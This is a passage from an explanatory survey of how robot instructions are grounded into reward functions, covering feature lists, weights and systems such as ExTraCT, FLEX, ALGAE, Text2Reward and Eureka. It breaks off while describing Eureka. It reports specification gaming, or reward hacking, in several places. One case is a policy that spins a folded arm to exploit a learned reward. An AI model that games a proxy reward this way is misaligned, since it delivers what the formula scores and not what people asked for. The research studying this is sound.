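# Grounding words in reward features: how language is turned into reward functions, and what happens when a word is matched to the wrong thing

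## From a sentence to a reward function

A reward function is a formula that gives a number to each situation a machine can be in, or to a whole course of behaviour. The machine looks for the behaviour with the largest total, so the formula is in effect its instructions. People usually give instructions in sentences, such as "put the mug away" or "keep clear of my laptop", and researchers in robotics and machine learning have built systems that turn these sentences into reward functions. Every such system has to match the important words to something a formula can compute, such as a distance, a force or a line of code. This is called grounding. If a word is matched to the wrong thing, the machine can score well on its formula while doing something nobody asked for.

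Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for actions that bring it closer to the goal, such as placing the mug in a sink, and negative reward for breaking the mug. The designer sets the rewards but doesn't program the movements. The robot finds movements that make its total reward as high as possible.

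### States, trajectories and policies

A state is a description of the world at one moment, usually a list of numbers. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025), a robot arm delivered a coffee mug across a table with a laptop and a person nearby, and each state was a list of 19 numbers. Three gave the position of the arm's gripper, nine gave its orientation, and seven gave the positions of the person and the laptop and the height of the table.

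A trajectory is the sequence of states the machine passes through in one attempt. In that simulation, each trajectory was 21 states long. A policy is the machine's rule for choosing an action in each state. A machine can get its policy by training, as the cleaning robot does, or by planning. The simplest form of planning is to score a set of candidate trajectories and carry out the best one.

None of this contains anything about what the person wants. All of that has to go into the reward function.

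### Features, weights and the linear reward

Preferences are hard to express using the 19 numbers in the state. People care about how close the coffee gets to the laptop, not the laptop's x-coordinate, so designers usually compute a handful of features from the state first. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which presents a method for correcting a robot's features through language, defines features as measurable properties of the environment. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used four relevant features for a coffee-carrying task: the distance to the laptop, the distance to the person, the height above the table and how upright the cup stays. They chose to measure distance horizontally, so a cup directly above the laptop is zero metres from it, however high the arm lifts the cup.

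A weight is a number that sets how much a feature counts and in which direction. The most common way to combine features and weights is the linear reward:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here s is the state, φ(s) (the Greek letter phi) is the list of k feature values in that state, and w is the list of their weights. The reward is the sum of each feature value multiplied by its weight. If the mug is 0.4 metres from the laptop and 0.6 metres from the person, and the weights are 1 and 0.5, the reward is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

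Merker and colleagues score a trajectory by adding up the rewards of its states. This sum grows with the number of states, so a robot with a positive reward for distance could raise its score by taking longer. Their trajectories all have 21 waypoints, which rules this out.

The sizes of the weights matter only relative to one another. Multiplying them all by ten multiplies every score by ten, so the ranking of trajectories stays the same. The signs also matter, and their meaning depends on how the designer has coded the feature. A positive weight favours keeping the mug far from the object if the feature is distance in metres, but near it if the feature is closeness. Hwang and colleagues use positive weights for closeness and negative ones for avoidance. The examples below use distance in metres, so a positive weight means that farther is better.

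Even a short list of features allows many different preferences. Hwang and colleagues used five (distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, plus the mug's orientation) and let each feature's weight be positive, negative or zero. That makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the one in which every weight is zero, and a two-word command has to specify one of them.

### Rewards that are programs or neural networks

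A reward function can be a program with conditions and stages instead of a weighted sum. For example, it might subtract ten points whenever the mug comes within 25 centimetres of the laptop and add a hundred when the mug reaches the person's hand. Language models can write such programs, which the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as compiling verbal descriptions into executable reward functions. The programs are fairly easy to read and change, but another survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), warns that they can be precise as code and still misaligned with the intended behaviour when the available variables miss an important aspect of the task.

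A reward function can also be a neural network that learns its scoring rule from examples. *Robometer* (2026) presents a network that takes in a video of a robot and a written task and scores each frame from 0 (the starting point) to 1 (a finished task). Engineers don't have to list the features, but errors are harder to find because the network has no explicit feature, such as "distance to laptop", to inspect. *RoboReward* (2026), which compares 22 models that score robot videos, reports that even small mistakes in the reward can affect how much a policy improves.

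In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out that the chosen features limit which rewards a robot can learn, whether it combines them in a sum or in a neural network. If no feature depends on where the person is, no combination of the features can express "keep away from the person". Feeding the network the raw state avoids that limit, but Hwang and colleagues note that the network then needs many demonstrations, or it will learn accidental patterns in the few it has.

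### The mug, the laptop and the person

A small example, adapted from the scene in *Masked IRL*, shows most of what can go right or wrong. A robot arm has to carry a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person, who says "Stay away." The robot can take one of four paths. Each path has two clearances, which are the mug's smallest distances from the laptop and from the person. The numbers are illustrative.

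| Path | Clearance from laptop (m) | Clearance from person (m) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.20 |

We treat the two clearances as the features of the whole path to avoid adding them up state by state.

Suppose the full sentence was "Stay away from the laptop." The laptop clearance gets a weight of 1 and the person clearance a weight of 0. The paths score 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.55, and the robot takes A. If the sentence was "Stay away from the person", the weights swap, the scores become 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20, and the robot takes B. The path chosen under each sentence scores lowest under the other. The person actually said only "Stay away", which fits both sentences.

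The intended reward is the reward function that would express what the person wants. The written reward, or proxy reward, is the one the machine uses, whether an engineer or the machine itself wrote it. If the person was worried about the laptop and the written reward measures the distance to the person, the robot takes B. B has the highest written reward of the available options, 0.60, but the lowest intended reward, 0.10.

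In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave that name to behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective but misses the intended outcome. In terms of rewards, the machine scores well on the written reward but fails the intended one. Dharna and colleagues treat "reward hacking" as another name for this.

### Four decisions between the words and the formula

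An engineer or language model turning "Stay away" into a reward function has to specify which feature the words refer to, whether more of it is good or bad, how much is enough, and how to weigh it against everything else the speaker cares about.

Grounding in the narrow sense is the choice of feature. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) describes a learner that separates this choice from the question of good or bad. From each of a teacher's remarks, the learner extracts a positive or negative sentiment and a set of target features that the remark is about. Ready-made tools can extract sentiment from text, and the paper calls finding the target features the harder part. That seems right in the mug example, since almost any listener would understand from "Stay away" that closeness is bad, but it is harder to tell what to stay away from.

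A plain linear reward can't represent how much clearance is enough, because the sixtieth centimetre adds exactly as much reward as the first. If the person would be happy with half a metre from the laptop, then both A and D will do, and the robot can choose between them on other grounds, such as length. Expressing this preference requires a threshold, either inside a feature or in a program.

The trade-off matters once the person cares about both objects. With equal weights the four paths score 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.75, so the robot takes D. It still takes D as long as the weight on the laptop is between about 0.9 and 2 times the weight on the person. Above that range it takes A, and below it B. No pair of positive weights selects C, although C is the only path that keeps the mug at least 25 centimetres from both. To get C, the designer has to write a different kind of rule, such as one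 that scores each path by the smaller of its two clearances. So even with the right two features, the form of the reward can exclude the path someone wanted.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* applies this split in its method. It uses a person's verbal corrections to work out which features matter, and demonstrations, in which the person shows the robot what to do, to work out how much they matter. This is plausible because "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" names an object but doesn't specify how much laptops matter relative to people.

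The four decisions are separate on paper, but mistakes in them can look identical to someone watching the robot. Say the person meant the laptop, above all, and the robot takes path B. Any of these written rewards would explain it:

| Mistake | Written reward | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong feature | Clearance from the person | B |
| Wrong sign | Minus the clearance from the laptop | B |
| Threshold too low | At least 0.05 m from the laptop, then the shortest path | B, if B is the shortest |
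| Wrong trade-off | Clearance from the laptop plus twice the clearance from the person | B |

Only the top row is a grounding error in the narrow sense. A single run of the robot won't show which row applies. Reading the reward formula will, if there is one, and a few more runs with the laptop and the person in other places may too.

### Ambiguity and vagueness

Two of these decisions correspond to two ways a command can leave its meaning open. A command is ambiguous when it could refer to two or more features. "Stay away", for example, could be about the laptop or the person. A command is vague when the feature is clear but the words don't specify how much of it is enough. "Stay well away from the laptop" leaves open whether 30 centimetres is far enough. Many commands are both. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) gives the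 example of "Move closer to the table" in a room with several tables, where the command specifies neither the table nor the distance.

Égré's encyclopedia entry *Vagueness* (2026) treats a word like "tall" as meaning "taller than t", with the threshold t left open. The possible precise meanings of such a word are close together, as 185 and 186 centimetres are, whereas the meanings of an ambiguous word such as "bat" are usually unrelated. "Well away from the laptop" is vague in the same way as "tall". With a threshold of 0.50 metres, paths A and D both pass; with a threshold of 0.58, only A does. The robot therefore stays 55 or 60 centimetres from the laptop, and few people would mind which. A mistake about the feature, however, moves the robot from path A to path B, which is half a metre closer to the laptop.

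Scholars disagree about what counts as ambiguity. Égré counts vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, since a vague word also has many possible precise meanings. Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and vagueness*, holds that the two differ in their essential features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) also distinguishes them, and it would probably not classify "Stay away" as ambiguous. The phrase "one of my sisters" has one clear meaning but leaves out which sister, which the entry calls under-specification. "Stay away" seems similar, since it has a single meaning but leaves out what to stay away from.

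Roboticists tend to call it ambiguous anyway, and their usage is more convenient for a reward function because, whether the word has two meanings or the sentence lacks an object, the robot has several candidate groundings and must choose one or assign probabilities to them. Some words don't fit the division at all. "Carry it carefully" might concern speed, tilt, or the distance to either object, and it also leaves open how to weigh these against each other. Égré counts that kind of openness as vagueness too, though much of the robot's difficulty with the word would be finding the features.

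## Matching words to a list of features, and extending the list

The simplest way to ground a command is for an engineer to list in advance everything the reward function can measure, and for a program to pick the entry that best fits the words. Several systems of the 2010s worked this way. In later ones, a language model can add, broaden or delete entries.

### Commands as reward templates

Early language systems for robots often translated a command directly into a sequence of actions. Such a sequence tends to suit only one situation. For example, "three steps left, then two forward" fails if someone moves a chair into the robot's path. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, translated commands into reward functions instead. The reward function specifies the goal, and a planner finds a route through whatever building the robot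 is in. Their trained model also worked in new environments and on a robot with a different set of actions from the one used in training.

Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017), in *Grounding Natural Language Instructions to Semantic Goal Representations for Abstraction and Generalization*, describe the method. The rewards consist of yes-or-no tests that pay 1 if true and 0 if false. For example, "blockInRoom block0 room1" pays 1 when a particular block is in a particular room. The system treats these tests as a foreign language and translates English into them with IBM Model 2, a statistical translation method from the early 1990s. For a command c, it looks for the reward r with the highest value of

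Pr(r) × Pr(c | r)

The first term is the probability of the task before anyone spoke, and the second is the probability that someone who wants that task would say these words. The training data came from demonstrations of people's commands being carried out. Inverse reinforcement learning can supply the reward for each demonstration by inferring one that would explain the behaviour. In an earlier technical report, *Translating English to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2014) describe the result as learning the meaning of individual words.

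A reward that names room1 can't be reused in another building, where room1 may be a different colour. The system therefore produces a template, called a lifted reward function, together with the properties an object must have to fill it. "Take the block to the blue room" becomes "blockInRoom block0 roomIsBlue", and a later step identifies which room is blue.

Karamcheti, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*, split the choice of template from the choice of property. Their system, DRAGGN, controls a simulated robot in Cleanup World, a flat grid of coloured rooms and movable objects. It handles "Go to the red room" in four steps:

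1. A neural network picks the template agentInRoom. It has six options: two goals (the robot in a room, or a block in a room) and four movements (up, down, left and right).
2. Another network picks the argument, roomIsRed.
3. A lookup table replaces roomIsRed with the identifier of the red room, say room1.
4. A planner receives a reward of 1 for being in room1 and 0 for being anywhere else, and finds a route.

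Picking the template and argument separately helps a model handle new combinations of them. A network that picks them as one unit can produce only the pairs in its training data. In one test, models trained on commands such as "up three" and "down four" had to follow new combinations such as "up four". The single-unit model got none of them right, while the version of DRAGGN with two fully independent networks got 97.0% right.

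The models did less well on goals. The three models in the comparison misread roughly one in seven of the 86 test commands (accuracy ranged from 84.9% to 87.9%), even though the data contained only six distinct goals and the test building was the same as the training one.

The lookup table works because every room in Cleanup World has a different colour. Suppose a building has two red rooms, room1 and room3. Both satisfy roomIsRed, but the table has space for only one identifier, chosen when the table was filled in. If the entry is room1 and the speaker meant room3, the robot goes to the wrong room and still receives the full reward of 1. The language networks have correctly interpreted "the red room" as a room that is red.

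Karamcheti and colleagues acknowledge that objects with overlapping attributes would need a more advanced module. Arumugam and colleagues give the example of a room with several chairs and suggest a parser that handles logical descriptions. Such a parser would help with "the red room next to the kitchen", but not with "the red room" when there are two red rooms, because nothing in the phrase distinguishes them.

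The list of templates causes a different kind of failure. DRAGGN can't express the second half of "Go to the blue room, but avoid going through the red hallway" because it has no template for it. Karamcheti and colleagues conclude that the command doesn't correspond to a traditional reward function, which seems too strong. A reward function that gave points for reaching the blue room and subtracted points for every step in the hallway would come close.

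### Matching a correction to a description

*ExTraCT* (Yow, Garg and colleagues, 2024) keeps a fixed list of features but describes each one in ordinary phrases. A person looks at a robot arm's planned path and types a correction, and the system adjusts the path directly, without writing a reward function. It still has to match the words to a feature. Each feature combines a quantity with a direction, such as "increase the distance to the laptop", so one match determines both what the words refer to and whether more of it is good.

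The list comes from eight templates. Two apply to each object in the scene (move closer, move further away), and six are for moving the gripper up, down, left, right, forward or back. A scene with two objects, a laptop and a person, would give 2 × 2 + 6 = 10 features. Each feature has several phrases attached, such as "Stay away from laptop" and "Avoid laptop" for increasing the distance to a laptop.

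Given an utterance l, ExTraCT looks for the most probable feature:

φ* = the feature φ with the highest P(φ | l)

It estimates this probability from similarity. A small language model turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like an arrow in space, and phrases with similar meanings should get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. If T_φ is the set of phrases for a feature and q(t) is the embedding of a phrase t, then

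P(φ | l) ∝ the largest value of cos(q(t), q(l)) for any phrase t in T_φ

Each feature gets the score of its highest-scoring phrase, and the system picks the feature with the highest score. If that score is below 0.6, the system can alert the user instead of moving. The formula assumes that every correction is about exactly one feature.

One of the corrections in the user study was "Stay further away from the pineapple." Because the scene contained a pineapple, the list had a feature for increasing the distance to it, with phrases such as "Move further away from pineapple" and "Stay away from pineapple", and another for decreasing the distance, with phrases such as "Stay close to pineapple". "Stay close to pineapple" had the highest similarity to the correction, so ExTraCT wrongly chose to decrease the distance. It then applied a force that pulled the points of the path near the pineapple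 towards it.

This is the wrong-sign mistake from the mug example. It happens because sentences with opposite meanings often share a subject and most of their words, which makes their embeddings similar. Yow and colleagues found that "Stay further away from the Egyptian cat" has a similarity of 0.91 with "Stay closer to the Egyptian cat", slightly higher than its similarity of 0.90 with "Walk a lot further away from the Egyptian cat". The cut-off of 0.6 does not prevent this mistake, because the wrong match scores well above it.

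ExTraCT still did better than LaTTe, an earlier system that learned to change paths directly from language. On 65,261 examples from LaTTe's own dataset, ExTraCT moved the path in the right direction 89.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for LaTTe. The whole difference came from corrections about distance to an object, where LaTTe scored 53.5%, about as good as guessing. In a simulated study where 15 people gave 225 corrections, ExTraCT scored 88.0% and LaTTe 55.6%. These figures measure only direction, so a path that moved one centimetre away from the pineapple would count as correct even if the robot should have moved farther.

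Only five of the 27 failures in the user study came from matching the words to the wrong feature. Ten came from corrections that named more than one change, such as "Move away from bottle and then closer to cup", which break the assumption that each correction refers to one feature. The other 12 asked for something that wasn't on the fixed list of features, such as "Move below the fridge". Yow and colleagues added the mismatched phrases to their templates and found that the matching errors disappeared, though they tested this on the same corrections that had supplied the phrases. Adding phrases would not have helped with the fridge request, because the list had no feature for them to describe.

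### Choosing what matters in a scene

Large language models made it practical to build a list of features for each task. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) starts from a demonstration in which a robot picks up an orange and brings it to someone. The robot could be learning to grab any object, to grab oranges or to hand things over. The instruction "bring me a fruit" shows that the kind of object matters.

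The LGA method first turns the camera image into a list of the objects in view. GPT-4 then answers yes or no to whether each type of object, and each colour, is relevant to the instruction. Finally, the system produces a simplified image that marks relevant objects with ones and everything else with zeros. The robot learns a policy by imitating demonstrations on these simplified images, and the policy never receives the words of the instruction. LGA doesn't produce a reward function, but a reward designer also has to choose the relevant parts of the state.

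The experiments used a simulator with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. The robot had to place objects, rotate them, or sweep them while avoiding an obstacle. Some instructions were ambiguous, such as a request for something that can hold water, which should cover a pan, a bowl and a container. Peng and colleagues report that LGA's selections resembled those of human designers but took much less time. The resulting policies also performed better when the training data contained accidental patterns or the instructions were ambiguous. The conditions were favourable because the simulator supplied perfect object labels and three of the authors decided which objects were relevant.

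Peng and colleagues want the smallest selection that contains everything the task needs. Leaving out something necessary makes the policy fail, while including too much means the robot needs more demonstrations to learn the same thing. But LGA can only select from what the image already shows, so a preference about something like the tilt of a cup needs a new measurement.

### Adding one feature at a time

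*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping group of researchers, presents ALGAE, a system that adds features to the list. It needs a short task description and a few demonstrations, and it alternates between proposing a feature and fitting the weights.

Suppose a robot carrying coffee has no feature for the laptop. The best path it can plan with its existing features goes straight over the laptop, whereas the person's demonstration goes round it. ALGAE gives GPT-4o both paths, the task description and the current list of features, and prompts it for the one missing feature that best explains what the demonstration did better. GPT-4o answers with something like "distance to the laptop" and writes the code to compute it. ALGAE then refits all the weights, plans a new path and compares it with the demonstration. If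 the two still differ too much, it repeats the process.

The fitting step uses maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that treats people as good but imperfect demonstrators. It assumes that the probability of someone demonstrating a trajectory τ is

p(τ | w) ∝ exp(w·φ(τ))

where φ(τ) is the list of feature values added up over the trajectory. Trajectories with a higher reward are exponentially more probable, but slightly worse ones remain possible. The fitted weights are the ones that make the actual demonstrations most probable.

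Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on three small grid worlds and on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. They scored each path from 0 (the worst available) to 1 (the best) under the true reward. When the hidden preference was to keep the cup away from the laptop and the goal position had changed since training, ALGAE scored 0.90. A language model that wrote all the features and weights at once, without seeing demonstrations, scored 0.63. Learning from the 97 numbers in the raw state scored 0.40, hardly better than a random path at 0.37.

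The advantage was smaller for other preferences. When the robot had to keep its distance from a person, ALGAE scored 0.66 and the language model alone 0.67. The test for when ALGAE should stop also relied on the true features to compare the two paths. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that in real use a person would instead judge whether the robot was behaving properly.

ALGAE cannot remove or change a feature. If GPT-4o proposes the distance to a bowl because the demonstration happened to pass near it, that feature stays on the list.

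### Testing the list and editing it

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* introduces FLEX, which can add, broaden and remove features. A person watches the robot and types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o then edits the feature list in three steps.

FLEX first checks whether the current features already cover the correction, and adds nothing if they do. Otherwise, the model proposes one new feature and writes its code. FLEX prompts the model to choose the most likely object when several explanations are possible, so it records only one reading of an ambiguous correction.

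In the second step, the model looks for the purpose behind the words and broadens any feature that is too narrow for it. Someone who doesn't want coffee on a laptop probably wants it kept off phones too, so "distance to the laptop" becomes "distance to electronic devices". This step depends on tags in the scene description. The laptop is tagged "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the model has to pick out "electronic" as the relevant tag. FLEX therefore still relies on a fixed list, but the list now contains object properties, which an engineer can write without knowing the task.

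The last step goes through the features one by one and removes those the task doesn't need. FLEX still fits the weights only to demonstrations, using the same formula as ALGAE, so it ignores the "even further" in "Stay even further away from the laptop".

The researchers first tested FLEX on a 9-by-9 grid. In the kitchen version, the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the starting feature list was wrong in one of seven ways. They compared FLEX with ALGAE, which starts with an exhaustive list and removes features that look irrelevant, and with a single prompt to GPT-4o for the whole new list. Scores again run from 0 to 1.

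| What the list needed | ALGAE | Exhaustive list, then removal | Single prompt | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Broaden | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Remove | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and broaden | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and remove | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Remove and broaden | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

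FLEX came first, as expected, since the researchers designed these scenarios around its three operations. The single prompt is the more informative comparison because it could in principle make any edit. It scored 0.99 on one of the combined tasks but only 0.64 on the easiest task, which suggests that splitting the job into separate questions makes the model more reliable.

Separate tests of the three operations found error rates of 8.6% for adding, 5.7% for broadening and 3.8% for removing. If the errors were independent, about one correction in six would include at least one wrong edit. The scores in the table are higher than this rate would suggest, perhaps because the demonstrations can offset some mistakes by giving an unnecessary feature a weight near zero. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer errors.

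The code for a feature can determine details that the user's correction left unspecified. FLEX's prompt for the robot arm includes a sample distance feature for GPT-4o to follow. The sample ignores any object more than 0.4 metres from the gripper, so a laptop feature written the same way would treat 0.4 metres as far enough, whatever the speaker had in mind. The sample also averages over all matching objects. If the gripper passes 0.1 metres from the only electronic device on the table, that adds 0.3 to the feature at each step, but if there is a second device at the far end, the same pass adds only 0.15. A robot could therefore be less careful around a phone because there is also a laptop on the table.

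A longer experiment followed a simulated arm through five corrections while objects came and went:

1. The person sees only a bowl, wrongly thinks it matters, and says "Go near the bowl." FLEX adds the bowl.
2. A laptop appears, and the person says "Don't spill on my laptop." FLEX adds the laptop.
3. The bowl now overlaps the laptop, so the robot is drawn to the thing it should avoid. The person says to ignore the bowl, and FLEX removes it.
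4. A phone appears beside the laptop. The robot avoids both, and the person is satisfied.
5. The laptop goes away, and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. The person objects, and FLEX broadens "laptop" to "electronic devices".

In the fourth stage, the robot already lacked a feature for the phone, but nobody watching could have known, because the phone was next to the laptop and avoiding the laptop kept the robot away from both. On average across this sequence and two similar ones with a candle and a bowling ball, FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept its high score. The other methods got worse as they added irrelevant features.

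Twelve people then gave their own corrections, each using FLEX, ALGAE and the removal method. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both other methods on understanding what they wanted. FLEX also beat ALGAE significantly on task performance and on avoiding unintended changes. The researchers had told participants which preference to teach, so the study doesn't show how well FLEX handles people's own preferences. The researchers expect FLEX to struggle with unusual preferences because its edits depend on the language model's common sense.

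### Short lists and long lists

A list of features can be too short or too long, and the four paths from the mug example show both problems. Suppose the person cares only about the laptop and demonstrates path A, which stays far from the laptop but passes close to the person.

If the robot's only feature is clearance from the person, it can explain the demonstration only by giving that feature a negative weight, so it infers that the person likes to have hot coffee close by. The fitting procedure has used clearance to explain behavior that depends on the missing feature.

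With both clearances on the list, the robot can learn the right explanation of the demonstration, but it can also still learn the wrong one. Under the formula from ALGAE and FLEX, with the clearances treated as features of the whole path, a weight of 10 on laptop clearance and 0 on person clearance gives path A a probability of 0.60. Weights of 0 and −10 give it 0.66, so the demonstration fits "go close to the person" slightly better than "keep away from the laptop". Both rewards choose path A, so the robot appears to behave correctly until the person moves to another seat.

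Tien, He and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They trained neural networks to predict which of two trajectories a simulated user would prefer, then used the networks as reward functions. The tasks were to move a simulated arm to a target, feed a patient with a spoon and scratch an itch on a patient's arm. Each network learned from 52,326 comparisons, and its input contained all the information it needed.

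| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The networks predicted preferences well but made poor reward functions. In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving, but the input also included joint angles and speeds. Faster movement happened to correlate with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive value. The policy then learned to fold up the arm and spin it as fast as possible, far faster than anything in the training data. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, performance improved almost in proportion to the number they removed.

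A shorter list doesn't prevent every mistake. In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Most of the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reduce the signed difference between the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance. A spoon behind the head has a negative difference, which the network scored as better than reaching the mouth. Removing irrelevant features didn't help because the spoon's position relative to the mouth was relevant. Using the absolute distance would have prevented this mistake.

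Tien and colleagues also tested what happens when the input lacks relevant information. A robot trained on a learned reward succeeded at feeding 97.3% of the time when the input included information about the food. Without it, the rate fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time without that information, so the failures came from learning the wrong reward.

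The scratching task gives the best evidence for adding features that correspond to whole concepts. More data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single feature indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. The network already received the positions and forces needed to work this out, but hadn't learned to combine them. Such a feature is close to what a person would name in words, so a language model might propose it.

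These results favour building a short list of features from what people say over giving a learner every feature and relying on the data to show which ones matter. The words contain evidence that the demonstrations lack. In the mug example, "Stay away from my laptop" rules out the idea that the person wants coffee nearby, which no number of demonstrations in the same seat would do. Masked IRL, the method of Hwang and colleagues, uses this evidence without shortening the list. It trains a neural reward to ignore the parts of the state that the instruction makes irrelevant.

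Relying on the words can also cause mistakes, because people don't mention everything they care about. Someone who says "Stay away from my laptop" probably also doesn't want coffee in their lap, but may think it too obvious to mention. FLEX's prompt for removing features calls for the minimal set, and its example keeps only the feature for the object the instruction names. A model that followed the example closely would remove the feature for distance to the person. FLEX's experiments couldn't detect this mistake, because the objects the speakers left out were either distractors, such as the bowl and the fridge, or things of the same kind as the ones they named.

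## Language models that write reward code

In ALGAE and FLEX, a language model writes the code for single features, and a fixed formula adds them up. In several systems from 2023, the language model sets the targets of a reward function or writes the whole program, including its thresholds, weights and stages. It can make all four decisions from the mug example in a few lines of code, and the person who gave the instruction may never know there were decisions to make.

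### The dictionary in the prompt

A language model can't write a reward function from the instruction alone, because the instruction doesn't specify what the robot can measure. The prompt also has to describe the robot's world, usually through variable names, comments explaining them, and functions the code may call. The model uses this description to match words in the instruction to things the code can refer to. For example, if the description lists a variable named cube_position, that variable is an obvious match for "the cube".

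Many words have no matching variable in the simulator. Suppose someone asks for "the coffee, quickly, while it's hot, and don't spill", and the simulator tracks positions, angles and time but not liquids or temperatures. The language model can match "quickly" to elapsed time. For "spill", it can build a substitute from the cup's tilt and speed. For "hot", it can use the journey time as a rough approximation or leave the word out. The program runs either way, and its output doesn't show that a word is missing.

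*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) includes this limit in its prompt, which allows the reward code to use only variables that the simulator already has. The rule prevents some crashes, but it also forces the model to express every instruction in terms of what the simulator's programmers happened to record.

### Filling in a form

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the language model the least freedom of the three best-known early systems. Their reward function always has the same form:

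R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · n(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here a is the robot's action. Each rᵢ is the difference between some quantity and its target ψᵢ, the function n turns that difference into a non-negative penalty, and wᵢ is the weight. If the target height for the robot's body is 0.5 metres and the actual height is 0.3, the difference is −0.2 and the robot receives a penalty. Engineers wrote the terms in advance. The language model, GPT-4, sets the targets and can switch a term off by giving it a weight of zero.

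One of the test instructions told a four-legged robot that it was late afternoon and that it should head towards the sunset. The system handles this in three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a form in ordinary English that describes how the robot could move, with blanks for things like the height of the body and the direction it faces. It fills in "west".
2. A second prompt lists the functions that the reward code may call and explains their inputs. The explanation for direction gives east as 0 and west as π, so GPT-4 turns the completed form into code with a target direction of π.
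3. A planner searches for the movements with the highest reward and keeps updating its plan as the robot moves.

Because the system plans instead of training a policy, a person can see the result almost immediately and type a correction. Yu and colleagues used four successive instructions to teach the robot to moonwalk on two legs.

The English form also makes the model write out steps that the instruction omits. When GPT-4 wrote code for "Open the drawer" without the form, the code often included a reward for the drawer being open but none for bringing the hand to the handle.

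Yu and colleagues tested 17 tasks, nine with the four-legged robot and eight with an arm and a five-fingered hand. The system reliably handled 90% of them, compared with 50% for a baseline in which GPT-4 wrote programs that combined ready-made movements.

The form limits what an instruction can mean. It has blanks for how often and how high each foot steps, but none for grace, and Yu and colleagues name "walk gracefully" as a request that would be difficult for their system. Their reward terms also can't change over time. The system can still handle some vague words, because the prompt tells GPT-4 to use its best judgement when it is unsure of a value. For "spin fast", GPT-4 picks a specific number of degrees per second without the speaker's input.

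### Describing the world in code

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write the formula as well. Engineers describe the simulator in a compact Python outline. The robot's entry lists its gripper position, its joint speeds and a function that checks whether it has grasped an object. An object's entry lists its position, its velocity and a function that checks whether it is still. Comments give details such as units.

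The system can also search a library for the instruction most similar to the new one and add that instruction's reward code to the prompt as an example. GPT-4 then writes a program, and the system runs it and sends any error message back to GPT-4, which repairs the code. Once the program runs without errors, the robot trains on it. A person watches a video of the result and describes what is wrong, and GPT-4 revises the program.

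On 13 of 17 tasks with robot arms, policies trained on this code did about as well as, or better than, policies trained on experts' rewards. The system also taught a one-legged and a four-legged simulated robot six new movements, such as a backflip. The researchers judged from videos that the robots succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts.

Feedback lets the user add details that the instruction left out. For one of these movements, the instruction was to make the four-legged robot lie down, but it didn't specify which way up the robot should be. Under the first policy, the robot lay down, but not the way up the user wanted. The user corrected the orientation, and the next policy got it right. The user might not have thought to mention orientation before seeing the video.

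Feedback also helped with a harder task, stacking one cube on another. The success rate rose from zero to nearly 100% after two rounds of feedback when GPT-4's first draft had drawn on an example, but rose less when the draft had been written without one. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how well other people would do.

### Training on many drafts

Eureka gives GPT-4 the task description and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations, so engineers don't have to write a separate description. It then works in rounds:

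1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently.
2. The system trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. A scoring rule from the benchmark, known as the fitness function, ranks the policies.
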